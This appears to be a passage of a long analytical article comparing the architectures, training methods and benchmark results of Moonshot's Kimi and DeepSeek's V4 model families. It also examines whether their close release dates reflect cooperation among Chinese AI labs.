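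The methods don't suggest an unacknowledged influence from Moonshot either. V4 has no linear attention, which Moonshot had moved to by then. MoBA selects blocks, as V4 does, but so did DeepSeek's own NSA, and MoBA has nothing like V4's merged entries. DeepSeek also didn't follow Moonshot in halving the number of attention heads. DeepSeek's researchers may have learned something from Moonshot's papers, but V4's attention can be explained without those papers.

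### Residual connections and mHC

The other change in V4 concerns the residual connections. The ordinary kind, which K2.6 uses, follows a simple formula:

x ← x + F(x)

Here x is the token's vector, and F is either attention or the feed-forward network. The addition lets information pass through the model unchanged where a layer adds nothing, and it gives the gradient a direct path back to the early layers during training. Very deep networks are hard to train without the addition.

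The drawback is that everything goes into one sum with equal weight. K2.6 has 61 layers that each add two outputs, so the final vector is the sum of the original token and 122 outputs. If these were all about the same size, each would make up less than 1% of the total. Later layers have to produce ever larger outputs to have any effect, and they can't separate an early result from the rest.

Hyper-connections, the ByteDance method that DeepSeek started from, replace the single vector with several parallel ones, called streams. V4 has four:

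X ← BX + C F(AX)

X stands for the four streams. A contains four weights that combine the streams into one input for F, so attention and the experts still work with a vector of the usual size. C contains four weights that distribute F's output among the streams. B is a table of 16 weights that mixes the streams. The model computes all these weights anew for each token.

Training became unstable because the model multiplies the streams by a new B at every step. For example, if two streams hold 10 and 2, and B has the rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), the streams become 8.6 and 4.6. Their sum rises by 10%, from 12 to 13.2. After 61 such steps, the sum would be more than 300 times its starting value.

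In Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), DeepSeek requires B to be doubly stochastic, meaning no weight is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. With the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the streams would become 7.6 and 4.4. Their sum is still 12, and it stays 12 after any number of steps because multiplying doubly stochastic matrices always gives another one. The mixing can move information between the streams but can't amplify it.

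The model first computes an unrestricted table and makes all its entries positive. It then divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeats this 20 times. Starting from the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), for example, the calculation settles at about (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63). DeepSeek also keeps the weights in A between 0 and 1, and those in C between 0 and 2, so that the streams can't cancel each other out.

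DeepSeek reported in its mHC paper that using four streams added 6.7% to training time. This is low for a method that carries four times as much data between layers, and DeepSeek achieved it by merging calculations and recomputing some results instead of storing them.

### Attention Residuals

Moonshot published its own replacement for residual connections in *Attention Residuals* (2026), five weeks before it released K2.6. It keeps the outputs of earlier layers separate and lets each layer choose how much of each to use. The choice works like attention, except that the layer looks back over earlier layers instead of earlier tokens:

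input to a layer = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Here v₀ is the original token vector, and the other v's are the outputs of the earlier layers. The model normalises each v, scores it by comparing it with a vector w that the current layer has learned, and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. If three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 0, the first receives 79% of the weight and the others a little over 10% each. At the start of training, every w is zero, so all outputs count equally.

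In the full version, the model must keep every layer's output. This adds a lot of overhead in large training runs, which divide the layers among many chips and would have to send all the outputs between them. Moonshot therefore also developed a block version, which adds up the outputs within each group of layers and chooses between the groups. About eight groups gave most of the benefit. This version adds less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to text generation time.

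In Moonshot's experiments with small models, the block version needed a fifth less computation than ordinary residual connections to reach the same prediction error. Moonshot then added it to the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear model and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4, and the score on HumanEval rose from 59.1 to 62.2. Gains on knowledge tests were smaller, and the MMLU-Pro score didn't change.

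In the trained models, layers still relied mostly on the layer just before them, as in an ordinary model. But some also drew on much earlier layers, and the original token vector kept some influence throughout.

Moonshot cited DeepSeek's mHC and tested Attention Residuals against a simplified form of it. The table gives the prediction errors for models of five sizes. DeepSeek's V4 report does not mention Attention Residuals.

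| Active parameters | Ordinary | Attention Residuals, block | Attention Residuals, full | mHC, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 | 1.906 |
| 241 million | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 | 1.869 |
| 296 million | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 | 1.807 |
| 436 million | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 | 1.747 |
| 528 million | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.694 |

Moonshot concludes that the full version outperforms mHC and that the block version matches it. The results broadly support both claims, although mHC has a lower error than the full version at one of the five sizes. Both methods clearly beat ordinary residual connections, and the differences between them are small.

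Moonshot's stronger argument is that Attention Residuals moves less data to and from memory than mHC. By Moonshot's count, mHC with four streams moves 34 vectors' worth of data for each layer and token, against 5.5 for the block version of Attention Residuals and 3 for ordinary residual connections. DeepSeek's own count for V4 is lower, at 20, because it merged several of the steps, but that is still well above 5.5.

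DeepSeek stores many entries for earlier tokens and selects from them, while most of Moonshot's new layers blend all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. The choices are reversed for earlier layers. DeepSeek blends their outputs into four streams, while Moonshot stores the outputs separately and selects from them. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes both residual methods as forms of memory and proposes a third, which reached a lower perplexity than either in models of 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Neither lab is therefore likely to have found the best solution.

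### K3 and V4.1-Flash

Kimi K3 was the first very large test of Moonshot's approach. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and accepts a million tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access their context, counts 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers in the released configuration. The ratio is almost the same as in Kimi Linear, though K3 is 58 times as large.

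SemiAnalysis describes each KDA layer as having 96 heads with a dimension of 128. The state of one layer would then contain about 1.6 million numbers, as many as an MLA layer of K2 stores for 2,700 tokens. Beyond that length, a KDA layer uses less memory than the MLA layer. K3's 24 MLA layers still store an entry for every token. If these entries are as large as K2's, they need about 28 gigabytes for a million tokens, several times as much as V4-Pro's whole cache.

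K3 also uses the block version of Attention Residuals. According to genaiassembling's blog post *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it has seven blocks of 12 layers and one of nine. The post also reports that Moonshot changed KDA itself by limiting how fast the state can forget, which keeps the intermediate numbers within a range that the chips can process at full speed.

Moonshot also changed the experts in K3, which has 896 per layer and selects 16 for each token. The model first compresses the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which makes each expert smaller. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, identifies this as the design Nvidia used in Nemotron 3 Ultra. To keep the experts equally busy, Moonshot replaced DeepSeek's method, which adjusts a bias in small fixed steps, with one that calculates the bias directly from the distribution of the routers' scores.

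In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI says all its changes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. It doesn't say how much of the gain came from KDA or Attention Residuals, and the figure also includes the effect of better data.

DeepSeek continued in its own direction with V4.1-Flash in September. The model drops HCA and uses a revised form of CSA in every layer except the first two, which attend only to recent tokens. Every layer in V4 builds its own entries, whereas in V4.1-Flash some layers build entries, others reuse them but make their own selection, and others reuse both. Each layer still has its own window of recent tokens.

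DeepSeek also reduced the work of the indexer. In the upper half of the model, the first indexer searches the whole text and selects a pool of candidates (16,384, for example), and later indexers search only that pool. Extending the context from 4K to a million tokens therefore raises the computation per new token by only a quarter.

With four-bit entries, the cache for the long-range part of attention takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash's. The cache for a million tokens fits in less than a gigabyte. K2.6 needs 70 kilobytes per token, nearly 80 times as much.

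V4.1-Flash also has a more efficient form of mHC. In V4, the model had to finish computing the weights in A before it could mix the streams for the next step, so it read the same data from memory more than once. V4.1-Flash uses the A from the previous step instead. This halves the data moved, from 20 vectors' worth to 10, and DeepSeek found almost no loss in quality.

DeepSeek has so far not adopted linear attention, but Moonshot has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November, Moonshot kept the 69 KDA layers and replaced the 24 MLA layers with a version of DSA. As Raschka explains, the new layers attend to at most 2,048 selected tokens instead of the whole text. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines more of the two labs' work, using Moonshot's KDA, DeepSeek's DSA and a four-stream version of mHC.

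## How the two models compared in tests

K2.6 and V4-Pro had similar overall test results in April 2026. V4-Pro did better on tests of factual knowledge and competition mathematics. K2.6 did better on some tests of programming and research with tools, and it scored slightly higher on the best-known independent index. These results provide little evidence about the effects of latent attention or Muon, because the models differ in too many other ways.

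### DeepSeek's comparison

The fullest comparison is in DeepSeek's V4 report, which sets V4-Pro's scores at maximum effort beside K2.6's. V4-Pro has two other settings, high effort and no reasoning before the answer. For maximum effort, DeepSeek trained the model with a smaller penalty for long reasoning and adds a prompt instruction that demands exhaustive work. The table gives a selection of the compared scores, in percent, along with V4-Pro's high-effort scores, which DeepSeek reports separately.

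| Test | Task | K2.6 | V4-Pro, maximum effort | V4-Pro, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 36.9 | 57.9 | 46.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.5 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 36.4 | 37.7 | 34.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | The same exam, with web search and code | 54.0 | 48.2 | 44.7 |
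| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 89.6 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
| Apex Shortlist | Hard competition mathematics | 75.5 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 80.2 | 80.6 | 79.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Longer and harder software tasks | 58.6 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 66.7 | 67.9 | 63.3 |
| MCPAtlas | Using a wide range of outside tools | 66.6 | 73.6 | 74.2 |

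At maximum effort, V4-Pro leads on 15 of the 19 tests for which DeepSeek gives a K2.6 score. Some of these leads are tiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, V4-Pro's lead of 0.4 points amounts to two of the 500 tasks. K2.6 leads on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Multilingual (76.7 to 76.2). DeepSeek writes that V4-Pro marginally outperforms Kimi on GPQA, but its table shows K2.6 ahead.

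V4-Pro's advantage depends heavily on the effort setting. DeepSeek gives high-effort scores for 18 of the 19 tests. With those scores, K2.6 leads on nine tests, V4-Pro leads on eight, and they tie on one. V4-Pro's lead on LiveCodeBench falls from 3.9 points to 0.2.

For reasoning tests without tools, V4-Pro's high-effort setting is arguably the fairer comparison with K2.6. Moonshot let K2.6 write at most 98,304 tokens per answer in these tests. DeepSeek gave V4-Pro a window of 128K tokens at high effort and 384K at maximum effort, about four times K2.6's limit. But users can choose maximum effort, so those scores still show what V4-Pro can do. Its lead in factual knowledge is large at either setting.

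### Where the K2.6 scores came from

On the twelve tests where the K2.6 scores match Moonshot's own, V4-Pro at maximum effort leads on eight and K2.6 leads on four, with no gap larger than six points. V4-Pro leads on all seven of the other tests, which include its five largest leads in percentage points.

One of those seven, GDPval-AA, belongs to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek probably ran most of the others itself. That doesn't necessarily mean it treated K2.6 unfairly, since two of the seven test factual knowledge, where a larger model usually has an advantage. But DeepSeek had much less reason than Moonshot to find the settings that suited K2.6 best, and it also decided which tests to add.

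DeepSeek left K2.6's entry blank on three tests, explaining that the APIs for K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 were too busy to answer some of its queries. Two of the tests use a million tokens of context, which K2.6 couldn't have handled anyway because its window is about a quarter of that. The third, one of V4-Pro's best, uses problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro would rank 23rd among human competitors. The table also has no tests with images, which K2.6 accepts and V4 does not.

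### Differences in the test setups

In tests of agents, the score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The two labs used different harnesses for the SWE-Bench tests. DeepSeek gave V4-Pro two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, with at most 500 steps and 512K tokens of context. Moonshot adapted SWE-agent, an existing open-source harness, and averaged its coding scores over ten runs. Kimi's launch post lists six tools, including separate ones for creating, viewing and changing files, and a context of 262,144 tokens. K2.6's lead of 3.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro and V4-Pro's narrow lead on SWE-Bench Verified may therefore come partly from the difference in harnesses.

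On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Moonshot used the default harness, Terminus-2, and DeepSeek used its own. DeepSeek had a technical reason to avoid Terminus, which sends the results of commands as if the user had typed them. V4 keeps its earlier reasoning throughout a task if those results arrive as tool messages, but with Terminus it may discard its reasoning after every command.

The comparison on Humanity's Last Exam has a further problem, because some of the exam's questions include images. For the version without tools, DeepSeek used K2.6's text-only score. For the version with tools, it used Moonshot's score of 54.0% on the full exam, although Moonshot had also published a text-only score of 55.5%. V4-Pro can't read images, so its 48.2% with tools is presumably a text-only score. If so, K2.6's text-only lead is 7.3 points, rather than the 5.8 points in DeepSeek's comparison.

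BrowseComp is one of the better matched tests, since both labs handled a full context window the same way. V4-Pro scored 83.4% and K2.6 scored 83.2%.

### Independent results

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. K2.6 scored 54 on the day of its release, placing first among open-weight models and fourth overall, behind models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that all scored 57. Four days later, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gave V4-Pro 52 at maximum effort, up from 42 for V3.2. V4-Flash scored 47.

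By 30 April, MiMo V2.5 Pro from the Chinese company Xiaomi had tied K2.6 for first place among open-weights models, with a score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60.

K2.6 led V4-Pro by two points on the index, although V4-Pro scored higher on at least half of the index's ten tests. According to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, K2.6 had the best open-weight score on three tests: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research. It was just behind V4-Pro on five others.

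The clearest difference was in how the models dealt with questions they couldn't answer. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, whose score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer costs nothing. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to get right. From the published scores and hallucination rates, one can work out roughly how each model responded:

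| | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience score | 6 | −10 |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 94% |
| Right answers (calculated) | about 32% | about 43% |
| Wrong answers (calculated) | about 26% | about 53% |
| No answer (calculated) | about 41% | about 3% |

V4-Pro answered more questions correctly, consistent with its large lead on SimpleQA-Verified. But when it didn't have the answer, it nearly always guessed. The SimpleQA score in DeepSeek's table counts only right answers, so it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. K2.6 would have been the safer choice for someone who can't check the answers, despite its lower score.

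V4-Pro did better on GDPval-AA, which covers office work such as preparing presentations and analyses. Its Elo rating was 1554, against 1484 for K2.6. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a 70-point gap means V4-Pro's work should win about 60% of direct comparisons. K2.6's rating had been 1520 four days earlier, so about half of the gap appeared after K2.6's release, perhaps because new models had joined the comparison.

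V4-Pro also used more tokens, producing 190 million in the index tests, while K2.6 used about 160 million for its reasoning. Running the whole index cost $1,071 with V4-Pro and $948 with K2.6, although V4-Pro was cheaper per output token.

### Two approaches to post-training

Part of the difference between the models probably comes from the labs' different approaches to post-training. DeepSeek trained V4's specialist models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favors those that score above the group's average.

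For tasks that are harder to score automatically than mathematics and code, such as writing an essay, DeepSeek had the model judge answers against written criteria, and trained it to judge better at the same time. It then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten specialist models into the final model.

Moonshot has not disclosed how it trained K2.6, but it says the model can coordinate a swarm of copies of itself, creating specialists when a task calls for them. In a sense this reverses DeepSeek's approach of merging specialists before release. The swarm raised K2.6's BrowseComp score from 83.2% to 86.3%. DeepSeek's table lists only the single-agent score of 83.2%, which is the right one to compare with V4-Pro but doesn't reflect the feature Moonshot most wanted to show.

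Training alone can change scores by far more than the gap between the two models. K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, but it scored 50.0% on Toolathlon, a test of work with many software tools, compared with 27.8% for K2.5. The score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 50.7% to 58.6%, and the score on GPQA Diamond rose less, from 87.6% to 90.5%.

DeepSeek's July update of V4-Flash is a similar case. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes the update as a fine-tune of the April model. The update raised V4-Flash's score on a newer and harder version of the Intelligence Index from 40 to 50, compared with 44 for V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many parameters.

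### What the scores show about the shared techniques

Both labs trained their models with Muon, so comparing K2.6 with V4-Pro can't show whether Muon helps. Only K2.6 uses latent attention, but V4-Pro also has 60% more parameters, different training data, new residual connections and different post-training. Any of these could explain a gap of a few points in either direction.

Test scores are also a poor measure of the benefits of these techniques. Latent attention is meant to save memory rather than raise scores. Muon mainly reduces the computation needed for training, so a lab could in principle reach the same scores with AdamW by training longer.

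DeepSeek tested V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro after pre-training, in the same framework with identical settings. V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests, with 13 billion active parameters against V3.2's 37 billion. DeepSeek attributes this gain in efficiency to architecture, data and training methods together. Because it changed all three at once, even this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

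The same comparison does help explain V4-Pro's largest lead over K2.6, which is in factual knowledge. After pre-training, V4-Flash scored 30.1% on SimpleQA-Verified and V4-Pro scored 55.2%. The two share a design and trained on similar amounts of text, so most of that difference probably comes from size, as DeepSeek also believes. Size may well explain V4-Pro's lead over K2.6 too, although DeepSeek's choice of training text could also matter.

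K2.6 combines DeepSeek's attention and expert designs with Moonshot's version of Muon. It was at or near the top of the open-weight models in April, which shows that these techniques work together in a very large model. To find out how much each technique contributes, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect, as Moonshot did with Muon at a much smaller scale.

### The labs' models in December 2026

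Moonshot now has the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, and about three months behind the best closed models. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. DeepSeek's newest released model in the sources from this autumn, V4.1-Flash, is much smaller. It scores 45 on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*), compared with 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same version (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but costs about an eighth as much per task. DeepSeek considers V4.1-Flash better than V4-Pro, and said in its announcement, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, that it would redirect V4-Pro's API users to the new model until V4.1-Pro was ready. In early November, V4.1-Pro appeared to be in limited testing, according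 to *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a news report by the Chinese technology site 快科技.

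## Whether the week shows an exchange among Chinese labs

Moonshot and DeepSeek learned from each other through papers and models published months before their April releases, which any other lab could also have used. The release dates add almost nothing to that evidence. Several commentators still took the week as a sign that the two labs, or Chinese labs in general, now advance together.

### Who reads the week this way

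On the evening of V4's release, Dong Yuqing (2026) counted a fifth "collision" between the labs. Dong's article on the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology is titled *两个广东人的五次撞车* ("Five collisions between two men from Guangdong"), after Yang Zhilin and Liang Wenfeng, who both come from that province. Dong argues that their labs have reached a tacit understanding in which each publishes its work and both advance faster than they had planned.

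Dong's evidence is mixed. Dong is right that K2 and K2.5 descend from DeepSeek-V3. Dong also writes that DeepSeek's January 2026 papers on mHC and Engram drew heavily on Moonshot's research, but points to no passage in either, and mHC started from ByteDance's hyper-connections. Moonshot's reasoning model K1.5 came out on the same day as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, so it can't have borrowed its reinforcement learning from R1, as Dong claims it did. Dong's only source for the mutual respect between the labs is an unnamed person in the industry.

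AI Proem's *Part 1*, a newsletter article about V4, describes Chinese labs as "starting to work like different departments inside one large AI company". It assigns architecture and efficiency to DeepSeek, coding to Z.ai, long context and agents to Moonshot, and images, voice and video to MiniMax, with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance bringing the results to users.

The argument behind this is that Chinese labs have too few advanced chips and too little money for each of them to solve the same basic problems. When one lab publishes a solution, the others can study it, skip the failed experiments and use their own computation for something else. People at Chinese labs told the newsletter's author that they were putting more effort into coding, agents and reinforcement learning while they waited for DeepSeek to release more of the lower-level work. Their accounts are more direct evidence than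 a coincidence of dates, although the author doesn't name them or their labs. The author also concedes that the labs are not literally one company and still compete for users, staff and capital.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, visited Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and other Chinese labs that spring. He writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that the community felt "far more like an ecosystem than battling tribes". Researchers spoke respectfully of their peers, and most respectfully of DeepSeek. But Lambert saw no master plan, and thinks labs release their models mainly for practical reasons, such as getting feedback from outside developers. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that tribalism between them is real, and that people may have hidden it from a visitor.

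### The earlier coincidences

In July 2026, the column *取次硅谷懒回顾，半缘DeepSeek半缘Kimi* on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) listed four pairs of coinciding releases, shown in the table.

| Date | Moonshot | DeepSeek | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | K1.5, a reasoning model | R1, a reasoning model | About two hours |
| February 2025 | MoBA, a paper on attention | NSA, a paper on attention | A few days at most |
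| April 2025 | Kimina-Prover, a theorem prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem prover | About two weeks |
| April 2026 | K2.6 | V4 | Four days |

Theorem provers are models that write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. In the column, the gap between K2.6 and V4 is three days instead of four. Dong counts five collisions but doesn't list them all, so there is no agreed rule for what counts as one. Such a list will easily grow if it can include flagship models, research papers and specialised models released up to two weeks apart.

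A rough calculation shows how easily releases can fall close together by chance. Suppose Moonshot and DeepSeek each published 12 notable models or papers on random days in the 15 months from January 2025 to April 2026. For any one of Moonshot's, the chance that DeepSeek published something within four days before or after is about 21%. Two or three of Moonshot's 12 would therefore be expected to have such a match by luck alone, or about seven if the limit were 15 days. The chance of at least one same-day match would be about a quarter.

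The first pair also probably had a common cause in OpenAI's o1, an American model released in September 2024 and the first well-known one to reason at length before answering. Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, later explained that the lab had seen the promise of long reasoning early but had put long context first because reasoning used so many tokens. According to *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, an article published on the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) on 1 December 2026, Moonshot gave reasoning higher priority only after o1 appeared. DeepSeek was working towards the same target, and both labs had a model ready about four months after o1's release.

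Almost any two leading developers of open models could have been paired by release date in April 2026, because Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, found that all of them had released something that month. Zhihu Frontier's *From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K2.6*, a weekly digest of discussions on a Chinese question-and-answer site, also covers new models from Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users on the same day as V4, Beijing time.

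V4 was also late. ChinaTalk's article *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which blamed the delay on changes in decision-making at DeepSeek and on moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips. 36Kr also reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. AI Proem heard that the work on Huawei chips alone had delayed V4 by almost three months. If V4 had come out when DeepSeek first intended, the two models would not have been released in the same week.

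Four days were too few for either model to influence the other. K2.6 was already public, and DeepSeek had been testing a version of V4 since 8 February, according to Dong. DeepSeek could take only test scores from K2.6 that week, for the comparison table in V4's report.

### Scarce chips and shared sources

Two labs can also make similar choices without any exchange, because they face the same limits. Lambert found that every Chinese lab he visited wanted more Nvidia chips and was making slower progress without them. A lab in that position has good reason to shrink its cache, use few experts per token and look for a more efficient optimizer, whatever its rivals publish.

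The labs also started from the same public research. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, says that many Chinese labs first built on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. Much of what DeepSeek added to V4 also came from American companies and universities, including OpenAI. Some of the features that Chinese models share are therefore likely to be common to all recent models.

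Shared limits can explain why two labs have the same goal, but rarely why their designs match in detail. Moonshot could have found its own way to a smaller cache, but it is very unlikely to have independently found one that runs on DeepSeek's V3 code and stores the same 512 and 64 numbers per token. DeepSeek's version of Muon includes Moonshot's correction for the shape of each matrix, with a citation. Both are clear transfers, while the two attention papers of February 2025 share only a goal.

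DeepSeek might have adopted Muon even if Moonshot had never worked on it, since Jordan and colleagues had already published the optimizer. But DeepSeek would have had to work out for itself why Muon worked less well in larger models. Moonshot ran the experiments that explained this, and DeepSeek could read the results. Muon is the best example of the saving that AI Proem describes.

### Whether the labs divide the work

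Moonshot did the work that made Muon usable in a very large model, so one of the most important transfers went from Moonshot to DeepSeek. This does not fit the comparison with departments, which implies a division of labor as well as borrowing. Under that division, DeepSeek would do the basic research for everyone, including work on optimizers and attention, and Moonshot would concentrate on agents.

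Moonshot also shows little sign of waiting. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Yang argued that the optimizer, attention and residual connections all needed rebuilding because the usual versions had become obstacles to larger models (李, 2026, *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*, for the Chinese news site Huanqiu). A week later, at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, he presented Moonshot's new version of each (李, 2026, *2026中关村论坛*). By then DeepSeek had its own new attention and residual connections. The two labs had therefore spent scarce computation on the same two problems, and a single company would try to avoid that duplication.

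That duplication was useful because it gave other developers two solutions to compare and combine. Moonshot later used DeepSeek's sparse attention in K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai used parts from both labs in GLM-5.3-Flash. AI Proem is right that labs absorb each other's published work, though later models are better evidence of this than the April ones. The fixed division of labour doesn't describe Moonshot well, but it may describe some of the other labs.

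Rapid copying also makes competition tougher. One contributor quoted by Zhihu Frontier argued that DeepSeek's early-2025 methods had let Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance and finally Tencent catch up with one another. In this account, no lab can now keep a lead in basic model technology for long, and users benefit from faster releases and lower prices.

### What the founders have said

Both founders explain why they publish, but the articles that present them as a pair don't quote either on learning from the other. Liang's reasons are better documented. In an interview that ChinaTalk translated in 2024, he said he wanted China to "gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding" on other countries' technology. He also doubted that secrecy protects a lab for long, arguing that "even if OpenAI is closed-source, it cannot stop others from catching up." Reuters repeated that quote in a January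 2025 profile, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

Liang took the same position with investors in May 2026. He told them that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and could still make money, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relies on a transcript of the meeting. The transcript's origin is uncertain. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) describes it as a PDF that began circulating on the Chinese internet. If the transcript is genuine, Liang's argument for openness is general and doesn't depend on getting anything back from Moonshot.

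The most specific account of one lab learning from the other concerns business. Late in 2024, Moonshot was spending heavily to advertise its chatbot. A person who had seen internal documents told 雷峰网 that the spending at one point exceeded 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a month. Many of the new users collected their rewards and left. Moonshot had already planned its marketing for February 2025 when DeepSeek's R1 won a worldwide audience with almost no advertising and overshadowed Moonshot's K1.5.

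A Moonshot insider, speaking under a pseudonym, told the site that the plans changed quickly and that people there became a little more patient. Dong similarly heard from the industry that Moonshot returned to basic research after DeepSeek's success. If so, DeepSeek influenced not only how Moonshot built its models but also what it worked on, which would not appear in a reference list.

There is little evidence of direct contact. On 10 January 2026, Yang spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing organised by Tsinghua University and Z.ai. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) names speakers from Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent beside him, but none from DeepSeek. One absence doesn't show that the labs never talk, and Lambert found that researchers often move between companies. But the transfers don't require private contact, because DeepSeek had published latent attention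 with V2, and Moonshot its method for Muon, more than a year before the April releases.

### Rivals for users, staff and investors

DeepSeek's prices put pressure on Moonshot almost at once. DeepSeek offered developers a 75% discount on V4-Pro until 5 May, then extended the offer to the end of the month. With the discount, a million tokens cost about $0.44 for input and $0.87 for output, against $0.95 and $4.00 for K2.6. DeepSeek also cut the price of cached input to a tenth across its models.

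AI Proem expects this pressure on prices to be temporary, because Moonshot and others can use DeepSeek's published methods to lower their own costs. That is plausible, but adopting the methods would take time. V4 was trained with its attention method, so Moonshot could not simply add that method to K2.6.

Investors compare the labs as well. Moonshot raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) reported on 7 May. DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round the same month. It raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), 40% of it from Liang, according to The Low Down. The Standard puts DeepSeek's valuation at about $52 billion and reports that pressure from Chinese competitors was one reason it accepted outside money after long refusing it. Before the round, DeepSeek had reportedly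 used Moonshot's valuation as a reference for its own.

Competition for staff can also spread knowledge. By April, DeepSeek had lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, according to ChinaTalk, which cites Chinese press reports. They took with them experience that no technical report contains. Companies don't lose researchers by choice, but the effect on the industry may be similar to that of an exchange.

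All of this could lead Chinese labs to publish less. ChinaTalk described V4's permissive licence as an exception as Chinese labs moved away from open releases. In July, in DigiChina's *Forum* on China's main AI conference, the policy analyst Kendra Schaefer noted speculation that the cost of training would eventually push the labs towards closed models. Labs that depend on selling access to their models have less reason to give them away to rivals.

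### The contrast with American labs

The newsletter AI Proem asks readers to imagine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each taking one part of the research and sharing the results, which is not how the leading American companies work. Anthropic, for example, has worked hard to run its models on chips from Amazon and Google, and nobody expects it to give that work to OpenAI. The newsletter contrasts this with DeepSeek's work on Huawei chips, which it describes as a service to all Chinese labs.

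The Huawei example is weaker than it looks, because each lab would still have to do much of the adaptation again. The code that DeepSeek released for spreading experts over many chips is written for Nvidia's hardware, and AI Proem itself acknowledges that other labs may not get the code tuned for Huawei. They do get a strong model that is known to run on Huawei chips, and Huawei gets a demanding program to use in improving its chips, both of which are useful.

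A lab's nationality is also a poor guide to whether it shares its work. Lambert calls ByteDance the only frontier lab in China that keeps its models closed, yet ByteDance's published research contributed about as much to V4 as Moonshot's did. OpenAI also keeps its best models closed, but DeepSeek took several techniques from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Nvidia, another American company, published the design that Moonshot used for K3's experts.

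The comparison is also biased because outsiders can see borrowing only where labs describe their methods. Anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can read Moonshot's paper on Muon, and those labs could use Muon in a closed model without having to tell anyone. Labs that publish therefore look more connected than labs that don't, even if both read the same papers.

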